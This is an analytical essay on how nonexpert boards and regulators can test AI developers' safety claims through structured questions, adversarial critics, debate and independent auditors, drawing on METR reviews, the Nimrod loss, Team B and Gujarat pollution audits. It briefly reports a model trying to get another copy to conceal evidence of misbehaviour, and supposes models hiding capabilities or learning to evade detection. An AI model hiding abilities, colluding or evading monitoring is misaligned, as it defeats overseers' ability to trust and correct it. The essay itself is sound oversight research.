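Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how much a few ordinary questions can uncover. The company had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, and it used AI research as an early proxy for other fields. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer rule much out, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined".

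That sentence sounds like unanimous expert opinion to a director. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the details behind it, nearly all of which she could have asked for herself.

*How many people did you ask?* Sixteen people may be too few to reveal a minority view. If one in ten researchers at the company thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them 19% of the time. A random sample of 50 would miss them 0.5% of the time.

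*Who chose the participants, and how well did they know the model?* METR recommended that Anthropic better describe what access participants had to the model and for how long. It especially doubted that people could judge the upper limits of a model they had barely used.

Experience may not be enough to make opinions reliable either. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomized trial that METR had run earlier, in which experienced software developers worked on their own projects with and without AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with the tools, although the developers believed that the tools had made them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, and newer ones may well save time. The result is still a good reason to ask for measurements as well as opinions.

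*What answers could they give?* The lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so Anthropic could have reported the same result whether all 16 employees put the chance at 0.1% or at 45%. A survey like this cannot support a claim that the risk is "very low", however many people take part. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

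*May I see the form?* Anthropic's form was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is a higher tier in the company's safety framework, and in the opening line Anthropic told staff that their answers would be a main input in ruling that tier in or out. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording could nudge people toward answers that understated the model's capabilities, though it rated the problem as minor.

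*Did anyone change their answer, and why?* Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card that five of the 16 had at first chosen an option above the lowest. It contacted the five and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

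The procedure was still lopsided, because Anthropic went back only to people whose answers implied more risk. If some of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out, so the corrections could move the result only toward safety. Contacting all 16, or adding a few of the 11 at random, would have been fairer.

*Did everyone answer?* One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in the public report and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software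 improvements, because leaving it out slightly overstated what the staff had ruled out.

*What result would have counted against the claim?* Five higher answers out of 16 did not count against it. A director could reasonably ask how many higher answers would have, and whether anyone had written that number down before the survey went out.

A person who knows nothing about AI could ask all of these questions. Two of METR's other criticisms need more background. One is that Anthropic had not explicitly argued that dangerous automation would appear in AI research before it appeared in fields such as biology. A director working through the parts of a safety case might have found this gap by asking why a result in one field would apply to another. She would probably have missed the other criticism, that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it. If models did all the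 engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results, progress could become far faster even if people still chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Anthropic had sent it some further evidence, including examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes, but METR also relied heavily on evidence from outside the company. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. METR would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

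A board deciding in February whether to release the model could not have waited for months of public use, because that use would begin only after the release. The directors would have learned from the questions only that the survey did not support the claim.

True claims with weak evidence may be common. Suppose, as an invented example, that management has approved 855 true claims and 60 false ones. Structured questioning stops half of the false claims, but also a fifth of the true ones because their evidence is poor. That leaves 684 true claims and 30 false ones, so the share of false claims drops from 6.6% to 4.2%. Of the 201 claims that fail, only 30, or 15%, are false, and most of the rest need better evidence. A board that treats every failure as proof of danger will often be wrong, and its managers may come to resent the questioning.

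The list needs a separate question about whether a model has crossed a threshold, as a later review on the same topic shows. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the company's August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A director who asked only whether the risk was low would have received an answer that METR endorsed, but might not have learned about the threshold.

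### Written assurances

METR uses structured questions itself. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it worried that its results might be misleading, for example if training had taught the model to hide what it could do. It therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" and reported that the answers increased its confidence in its measurements. The public cannot see exactly what OpenAI promised, because METR removed the checklist's specific language from its published report, as Sato explained in a comment on LessWrong.

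For a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of the assurances, each beside the assumption it was meant to support. The first two columns below paraphrase four of these pairs, and the third lists a record that an overseer could request for each.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI stated | A record that would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training did not encourage the model to hide relevant information. | There was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning. | The list of behaviors that training rewarded |
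| METR's results fit what OpenAI's researchers know. | No known evidence directly contradicts METR's core results. | Internal test scores, and the names of the teams consulted |
| METR had the methods that get the most out of the model. | OpenAI had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically. | The tools and instructions that OpenAI's own staff use |
| The model has no unusually easy chance to sabotage security. | It does not access or perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. | Access permissions and approval logs |

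"We tested the model thoroughly and have no concerns" is hard to prove wrong. By contrast, a single log entry could contradict the statement about security functions, and an employee who reads that statement may know it is false. Having to write an answer down also forces someone at the company to find out the facts. An executive who would reassure a board in conversation may hesitate to sign a statement that a colleague could refute.

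Written answers also make the qualifications easy to see. OpenAI ruled out *direct* training pressure, but not indirect pressure. It said it knew of no contradicting evidence, but a reader might wonder how many people it asked. *Some* human oversight could mean careful approval of each action or an occasional glance at a dashboard. These qualifications may all be honest attempts at accuracy, and a questioner can follow up on each. In another entry in its summary, METR supports its forecast of future capabilities by saying only that OpenAI shared confidential information. METR may have learned a good deal from that information, but outside readers have no statement to hold OpenAI to.

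METR wrote that it had not independently verified the statements and assumed they were true. How much they should reassure readers depends on what OpenAI would have written if there had been a problem. A company that knew of a problem would have had to lie, disclose it or leave a revealing omission, but one that was unaware of it would have made the same statements in good faith.

In early 2026 METR piloted a questionnaire in a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes what the companies supplied, including information about how they used AI agents internally and monitored them. METR also received statements that the companies had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. This mattered because METR was judging whether people could catch a misbehaving model by reading its reasoning, which works badly if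 the model has learned to write reasoning that looks good to the reader.

Because the statement includes the word "intentionally," a company that had trained the reasoning by mistake could also make it truthfully. Companies do make mistakes in training, as Anthropic admitted with Mythos Preview. A board or regulator could then ask what checks would have caught an accident and when someone last ran them.

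A questionnaire becomes more useful when the overseer sends it again. OpenAI gave METR updated answers to its key claims for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) combined questionnaire answers with a staff interview, scores on 212 benchmarks and a small number of its own tests. A regulator that puts the same questions to every developer every few months can see, without technical knowledge, which developers have stopped answering directly and which have qualified their promises, for example by changing "all" to "nearly all".

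Even true answers can be hard to interpret. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported these incidents, but said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Checking this would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which an ordinary evaluation before release does not provide. A fall in reported incidents could therefore mean that models are misbehaving less or that the company is missing more of their misbehavior. A director who asks how many incidents there were this quarter should also ask how the company would know if it had missed any.

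### Rehearsed answers

Developers can prepare for a fixed list of questions, and by the third meeting the head of safety will have a polished answer to each. Directors who cannot judge the content of the answers may judge the delivery, and so rate a fluent speaker with a weak case above a hesitant one with a strong case. A list may even make oversight worse if a director takes confident answers to every question as proof that she has been thorough.

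Some preparation is welcome because it gives the company time to find out what is true, but the company may spend that time on presentation instead. A board can reduce this risk by asking for raw records, because a polished reply cannot change what is in them. METR learned about the "<50%" option and the leading title because Anthropic sent it the survey questions. Even an honest summary of the results would probably have left out both. A director could have spotted both problems by reading the survey form.

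Most technical records are harder to understand than a survey form. METR had extensive non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), yet it found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR's researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain about it. A director gains little from receiving data that specialists on both sides cannot interpret with confidence. She should ask for records in which she can check a date, a count, a name or specific wording.

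She can also ask several people the same question separately. Suppose two of a company's twenty safety engineers know that a filter is off for some users. If the director asks one engineer at random whether the filter covers everyone, she has a 10% chance of reaching someone who knows. If she asks five, the chance is 45%. This works only if the engineers are willing to tell her, so she should choose them herself and see them without their manager. Differences between honest answers also show her which parts of the claim the company has not settled. In the survey case, talking to two of the four employees who had moved to a lower answer would have been more useful than another presentation about the result.

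Finally, a board member or regulator can ask for the tests that went badly. Any serious testing program produces failures, so a developer that reports none has either tested too leniently or left something out. A request such as "Show me the three worst results from the past six months and what you did about each" is hard to answer with generalities. It is partly a question about process, so the company's records should contain the answer. Because the developer chooses which results to call worst, the questioner also has reason to request the full list of tests and pick a few others from it.

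### How many false claims would get through

METR's reviews show that specific questions can expose weak evidence, but METR's staff are specialists. Salaudeen and colleagues work through an example for policymakers but don't test whether policymakers who use the questions make better decisions. In a direct experiment, researchers would give lay directors safety reports, some containing planted false claims, and give only half of the directors a question list. The researchers would then count how many false claims each group accepted and how many true ones it rejected. Without such results, any false-pass rate for structured questioning is an estimate based on reasoning.

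The rate is probably lowest for process claims, because passing off a false one would require someone to forge a record and several people to tell the same lie.

For safeguards, the questions are useful for finding gaps in coverage. Anthropic would have found it hard to answer "For which users is this filter switched off?" without mentioning its contractors, if the person answering knew about them. The questions are much less useful for judging whether a filter is strong enough, because the developer can report only the attacks it knows about.

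Structured questioning is least likely to catch false claims about a model's capabilities. If a model had hidden an ability from its developer, the developer's written answers would be sincere, its records would match them, and every engineer the director questioned separately would tell her the same thing.

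## Adversarial briefings

In an adversarial briefing, the overseer commissions a critic to argue that a developer's safety claim is false or unproven, and hears both the critic's case and the developer's before deciding. The critic will more often be able to show that the claim is unproven, for example because the developer's tests were too short or too easy.

Adversarial briefings resemble devil's advocacy, which a Macmillan textbook describes as raising counterarguments, sincere or not, to test an idea. An assigned devil's advocate is usually a member of the group who argues against the idea for one meeting, without special preparation. The critic in an adversarial briefing has documents and time to prepare, and ideally already doubts the claim.

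In dialectical inquiry, the opponent also proposes a complete rival plan. A board might compare a full release in June with a limited release in September. The method suits choices between strategies better than questions of fact, such as whether a filter works.

The critic in an adversarial briefing looks for flaws in the developer's safety argument, unlike a red team, which attacks the system itself. In adversarial collaboration, two researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand which results would count against each one's view. The study can settle a dispute that a briefing would only describe, but it may take months.

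### From commission to decision

No standard procedure exists for boards or regulators. A workable one would have five steps:

1. The overseer, not management, commissions the critic and states in writing which claim the critic should attack.
2. The critic gets the documents that the authors of the safety case had, including raw results and failed tests, and may question staff. For a risk report of nearly 200 pages, she needs weeks rather than days.
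3. The critic and the developer exchange written cases on the same day. They then write a joint statement of what they agree on and what evidence would settle each disagreement.
4. At the briefing the developer speaks first, the critic responds, the developer replies and the critic has the last word.
5. Each director privately records whether she accepts the claim and how confident she is, once before the briefing and once after it. The board also keeps a list of unanswered objections, with a person and a date for each.

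The second step matters most, because a critic without access will probably find little even if the claim is false.

Speaking order can also affect the result. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had debaters write at the same time because earlier evidence suggested that speaking second can sway a judge. Giving the critic the last word should therefore lead a board to reject more false claims, but also more true ones. A board that would rather delay a safe model than release a dangerous one should accept that tradeoff.

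### Listing the ways an argument could fail

Safety engineers use the term *defeater* for a specific reason why an argument might fail. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, used this idea to build a method called eliminative argumentation. People using it become more confident in a claim by thinking of reasons to doubt it and ruling them out one at a time.

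For example, the claim that a lamp will light when someone flips the switch could be false because the bulb has burned out, the power is off, or a wire is loose. Checking each of these gives better grounds for confidence than remembering that the lamp worked yesterday, since the bulb could have burned out overnight.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) defines three kinds of defeater by the part of the argument they attack. The table applies them to the example from the discussion of structured questioning, an invented bioweapon filter that twenty testers failed to get past in two weeks.

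| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Invented example | What could close it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebutting | The claim | Some users reach the model without passing through the filter. | Logs showing the filter running on every account |
| Undermining | The evidence | The testers knew too little biology to try the best attacks. | A new test with experienced biologists |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | Real attackers could spend months on it, so two weeks of failure proves little. | A much longer test |

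*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this approach to the most capable AI models. For each defeater, the safety team and its reviewers build an argument to show whether it is true. They can drop the defeater if they refute it, but if they sustain it, the developer has to change the system or the main argument. They can also accept it as a residual doubt. The safety case is incomplete until they have dealt with every defeater in one of these ways. Because AI safety teams work under time pressure, the paper also proposes a way to decide which defeaters to address first.

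Goodenough and his colleagues express progress as the number of defeaters eliminated, such as eight out of eleven. That doesn't mean the claim is 73% likely to be true, because the list includes only the defeaters somebody thought of, and the three remaining may be the most serious. A developer could also improve its score by listing trivial defeaters and refuting them, so the critic should write the list.

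Directors can close some defeaters themselves, for example by reading the logs in the first row. They usually can't judge others, such as a claim that a test was too short, and the developer should need the critic's agreement to close those. A stubborn critic could then keep them open forever, so the joint statement should record in advance what would close each one.

The method is still immature. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a search of papers published from 2004 to 2024, many of which contained part of a safety case but no defeaters. The search and the researchers' own safety arguments for small drones together yielded only six usable arguments, from ten papers. In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues write that engineers describe defeaters inconsistently and that reviewers find them hard to check. They propose a standard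 record for each defeater, which would also help a board follow an objection from one meeting to the next.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refueling and ignited on a hot duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

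Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the executive summary by Haddon-Cave, who found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and at meetings in 2004 it gave its customer the misleading impression that the work was complete. The duct that later ignited the fuel was among the hazards marked both "Open" and "Unclassified". The Ministry of Defence's team then rated that hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off on the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

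The fatal hazard was already on the list, so a critic would not have had to discover it. A critic assigned to argue that the safety case was unproven would have had good reason to count the open hazards and tell the ministry how many there were. She could also have pointed to a similar duct that ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004. QinetiQ was supposed to be independent, but nobody there had the job of finding fault.

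In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that officials had signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers who operated the aircraft had played no part in writing it, and few knew it existed. He thought military safety cases had become self-fulfilling prophecies because the people writing them set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. He still considered safety cases invaluable when used properly, but recommended calling them "risk cases".

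The Nimrod is a single case, and Haddon-Cave studied it because it ended in disaster. Other one-sided safety cases may have reached the right answer. But AI developers also write their own safety cases, and a series of models without a catastrophe could encourage the same belief that the next one is "safe anyway".

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Most experiments on organized dissent have tested the form that takes the least effort, an assigned devil's advocate. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk write in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry had both improved group performance compared with relying on unchallenged expert advice.

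Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two methods directly in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* by giving 25 groups a complex planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate took longer but identified better assumptions. The sample was small, but safety cases often go wrong in their assumptions, so the result gives a board some reason to ask for criticism rather than a rival plan.

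The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that an assigned role can replace real disagreement. In one of her earlier studies, people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose own view was unknown. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, as measured by the quantity and quality of the solutions that people produced.

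Even a devil's advocate who believed the assigned position did worse than the sincere dissenter, so the role itself seems to be part of the problem. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that you can't argue with someone who is pretending. She added that a lone challenger frees others to disagree with the majority, even if the challenger is wrong.

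Her findings are compatible with Schwenk's, because he compared having a devil's advocate with having no critic, while she compared a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter. Neither measured how often people accept a false safety claim, and producing more solutions is only loosely related to that. The practical advice for an overseer is to look for someone who doubted the claim before being offered the job of critic. If no such person is available, an assigned critic is probably still worth having.

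### Can a lay judge pick the right side?

The experiments closest to a director's situation come from AI research. Researchers want to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by judging arguments between two systems. They usually compare this with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may ask questions. A board that hears only from management is in much the same position as that judge.

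In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people hard questions about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read. Two AI debaters who had read the story argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote from it, and a tool marked each quotation that matched the text. People were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single AI adviser and 88% with a debate, close to the 89% that researchers had recorded for people who could read the story.

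Another 2024 study, by Kenton and colleagues, used AI models as judges instead of people. According to Carro and colleagues, it found that when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge to draw on, debate did not consistently beat simply asking the judge for an answer. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, in which debate helped only if the debaters could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could. A critic who knows no more than the directors is therefore unlikely to help them much.

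Later studies used claims about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges who read debates about disputed factual claims were right 70.1% of the time.

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people online for experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules). About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance. Because the debate group happened to start well below 50%, the nine-point gap between the two groups at the end may be a fairer measure of the benefit than the 16-point rise.

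The difference between 88% and 57.6% matters a great deal to an overseer. The earlier invented example, in which management approved 855 true claims and 60 false ones, illustrates this if we assume that judges make mistakes equally often on both kinds.

| Accuracy of the judges | Chance that an accepted claim is false | Chance that a rejected claim is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88%, as in Khan and colleagues | 0.9% | 34% |
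| 57.6%, as in Carro and colleagues | 4.9% | 9% |

Without any briefing, a claim has a 6.6% chance of being false. At the lower accuracy, a director learns little when a claim passes, and most of the claims she rejects are true.

The two experiments differed in several ways, so the exact cause of the gap is unclear. Khan and colleagues trained their judges and kept the best 21 of 30, while Carro and colleagues' participants each judged one debate. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the stories also contained the answers, and the judges knew which quotations were genuine. A board can copy that last feature by requiring both sides to attach the record behind each factual statement and having someone check the attachments before the meeting.

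A board might not need a live debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the strongest alternative to debate was "double consultancy", where the judge hears a separate case for each answer. If time is short, two papers arguing opposite sides may provide part of the benefit of a debate.

Carro and colleagues also found that judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. When the researchers combined individual answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussing the debate in groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Directors should therefore write down their own answers before they discuss them.

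### Opposed experts outside the laboratory

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution, later known as the science court, to settle the scientific part of public controversies. Advocates for each side would present evidence and cross-examine each other. A panel of scientists from neighboring fields would publish its findings of fact and leave policy to elected officials. No government set up a permanent science court. Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so cleanly. A claim of "very low risk", for example, combines an estimate with an opinion about how much risk counts as low.

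Kantrowitz also wanted scientists to be the judges, so his proposal doesn't support the idea that nonexperts can decide such disputes. But an overseer can still ask the narrower kind of question he proposed. A briefing is more likely to settle whether the filter runs on every account than whether the company is being responsible.

Ordinary courts rely on judges who aren't experts in the technical subjects they rule on. In Australia and England, a judge sometimes questions opposing experts together, a practice lawyers call "hot-tubbing". The experts first meet and write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree. The judge then takes them through the disagreements one at a time. Each expert can immediately correct the other, which gives both a reason not to exaggerate. However, courts seldom find out later which expert was right, so it is hard to tell how many mistakes the practice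 prevents.

The method's best-known failure took place inside the US government in 1976, when outside experts known as Team B received the same classified data as the intelligence agencies and wrote rival assessments of Soviet nuclear forces. A presidential advisory board had pushed for the exercise because it believed that official estimates were too low, and some had been. CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* records that analysts in 1964 expected 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but the actual number was 1,371.

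Team B consisted of three panels. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the two technical panels had a real exchange with the official analysts and clearly contributed something. The third, on Soviet objectives, represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", and the committee concluded that the panel's membership had predetermined the outcome. This panel spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although the advisory board and the director of central intelligence had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the current one. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate critics. Somebody also leaked details to the press, where they appeared in one-sided form.

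The committee did not try to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union, but Team B turned out to be wrong on important points. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had built 235. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, a hostile account, adds that Soviet military production had begun to stagnate by the mid-1970s and that Team B dismissed the trend.

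Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing bad habits such as mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks as you do. The CIA history finds the same habit in estimates from the 1950s and 1960s. Team B was therefore partly right about how the analysts reasoned, even though it overstated Soviet strength. An overseer can use a critic's list of flaws without adopting the critic's estimate. She should also choose critics who disagree among themselves, and ask the developer to send senior people to answer them.

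### Doubt, balance and persuasion

Opponents of a claim can manufacture doubt, as tobacco companies did for decades by paying for research and experts to make the link between smoking and cancer look unsettled. Similarly, a hired critic of an AI model can always ask for one more test. Requiring critics to state what would resolve each objection should make this harder, because "more research is needed" would not meet that requirement. Team B offers some support for this remedy, since its technical panels were useful, while the panel with one-sided members and a very broad question was much less so. This suggests that the risk of manufactured doubt is a strong reason not to choose critics for their conclusions, but a weaker reason to avoid narrow criticism that someone can check.

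A related worry is false balance. If a developer and a critic each speak for 30 minutes, directors may assume that each is about as likely to be right. The debate experiments can't show how serious this is, because the researchers always assigned one speaker to the right answer and one to the wrong answer. In the invented example, more than nine in ten claims are true, so even judges who are right 88% of the time would reject about 103 true claims and 53 false ones. The worry is therefore justified if the board treats the briefing as a trial and votes for a winner, but has less force if the board uses it to collect specific objections and has someone investigate them before rejecting any claims.

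The last objection is that the better speaker will win. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models tried to persuade people of true and false answers. When people were unsure, arguments for false answers worked as well as arguments for true ones. They were less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth, and directors seldom have that confidence about a new model's abilities.

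Khan and colleagues found that a more persuasive single adviser made AI judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters on both sides made them more accurate. The extra skill helped debaters arguing for the true answer more than those arguing for the false one. But these debaters were well matched and had a text to quote from. The junior analysts who faced Team B were poorly matched with their opponents, and much of the argument about Soviet intentions could not be checked against any document.

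The objection that directors may side with the better speaker is mostly a reason to add a critic, because a persuasive speaker is a greater danger when the board hears only from management. It is also a reason to rely on written cases, which give a fluent speaker less of an advantage and give directors time to check the attached records.

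## Independent technical advisers

After reading two opposing cases, a director may still be unable to tell whether the attached records support either one. An *independent technical adviser* is an expert whom the overseer engages and who answers to the overseer, not to the developer's management. This accountability defines the role, since management can hire people with the same skills.

A consultant hired by management may be as good as the board's own adviser, but management frames the questions, receives the report first and can decide not to show it to the board. An *external auditor* is an outside body that checks a developer against a standard, or against the developer's own claims, and issues a conclusion. These include the auditors that signatories of the White House Accord must engage by 31 December. An auditor answers the question in its contract, but a director can ask her own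 adviser anything, including whether that question was the right one.

A nonexpert director may have a colleague on the board who knows the subject. An expert director has a vote and can press management in meetings, but shares responsibility for the company's commercial success. One person is also unlikely to know enough about biology, computer security and machine learning.

Calling someone independent settles very little, as QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod safety case showed.

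### Terms of engagement

A developer that selects its own reviewer can look for one who will approve its claims. Suppose three qualified reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of approving a particular false claim. If the developer can find out what all three would decide before hiring one, it has a 66% chance of finding a reviewer who will approve the claim. Reviewers who know that developers can do this also have a reason to become known as lenient.

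Whoever pays an adviser influences her mainly through the prospect of more work and the size of the fee. An adviser paid for two days of reading won't rerun an experiment. Payment by the developer does less harm if the developer can't choose or dismiss the adviser.

An adviser's access determines which errors she can find. She can check the reasoning with the published report alone, but she needs the raw results to check the numbers and the model itself to find out whether the tests missed something. Developers have a legitimate worry about giving this access, because thieves could steal their secrets from the adviser. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

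Developers also ask for some say over what an adviser publishes. A right to correct factual errors is harmless and usually improves the report. A right to redact secrets preserves the conclusion but may remove the reasons for it. A right to veto publication is much worse for outside readers. If a developer blocked every unfavorable review, readers who didn't know how many reviews had taken place would learn nothing from the favorable ones that were published.

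The last term to settle is who will read the report. A company may have good reasons to keep a detail from its competitors, but those reasons rarely apply to its own directors. An overseer should therefore insist on receiving the complete version from the adviser rather than from management.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

The strongest evidence that these terms matter comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

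Since 1996 Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water emissions, and sent the results to the regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports. But plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

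The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. For a randomly chosen half of them, Duflo and colleagues changed the arrangement in four ways:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a "back-check" but not which readings the engineers would choose.
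4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants that had kept the old system, which let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual chimney emissions.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, an air pollutant. In the back-checks, 59% did. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, but only 19% of back-check readings fell in that range. A reading in that range shows compliance without looking suspiciously low.

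Across all pollutants, about 44% of readings at these plants were over the limit, and auditors falsely reported 29% of all readings as within it, which means they passed roughly two violations in three. Under the new arrangement, about 38% of readings were over the limit and auditors falsely passed about 5% of all readings, or one violation in seven. These false-pass figures are net, so the actual rates may be somewhat higher if auditors also reported some compliant readings as violations.

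The difference would matter a great deal to a board. Suppose management has approved the invented set of 855 true claims and 60 false ones, and every true claim also passes the outside review. If the reviewer passes 65% of false claims, the chance that an accepted claim is false falls from 6.6% to 4.4%. If the reviewer passes only 14% of them, it falls to 1%.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant in the new scheme than at one in the old, so better auditors did not cause the improvement. An overseer who checked only a reviewer's credentials would have missed this difference.

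About six months after the last audits, plants in the new scheme also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over it. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the gap. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated gap fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

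Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so it is unclear how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because back-checks do little if a plant can still hire the most lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had an effect. Reported pollution under the new scheme fell through the first year, then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began.

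### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The finding most likely to carry over is that the same audit firm, with the same staff, reports differently depending on who chooses it and who checks its work, since nothing about this is specific to auditing chimney emissions.

The back-checks are harder to copy. Two competent engineers who measure sulfur dioxide in the same chimney should get similar answers, which can be compared with a numerical legal limit. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for measuring whether a model could replace a rare bioweapons expert. By running the same tests, a second evaluator could discover that the first had skipped them or misreported the scores, but not that the model had hidden an ability both times. Back-checks would work better for process claims and for the coverage of safeguards,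 where someone can go back to the logs and count.

AI also has too few firms for a lottery to achieve much. Gujarat's regulator could draw on dozens of auditors and hundreds of plants, but only a handful of organizations can evaluate the most capable AI models, and half a dozen companies build most of them. A regulator or board could still choose the evaluator itself, which would stop the developer from shopping around.

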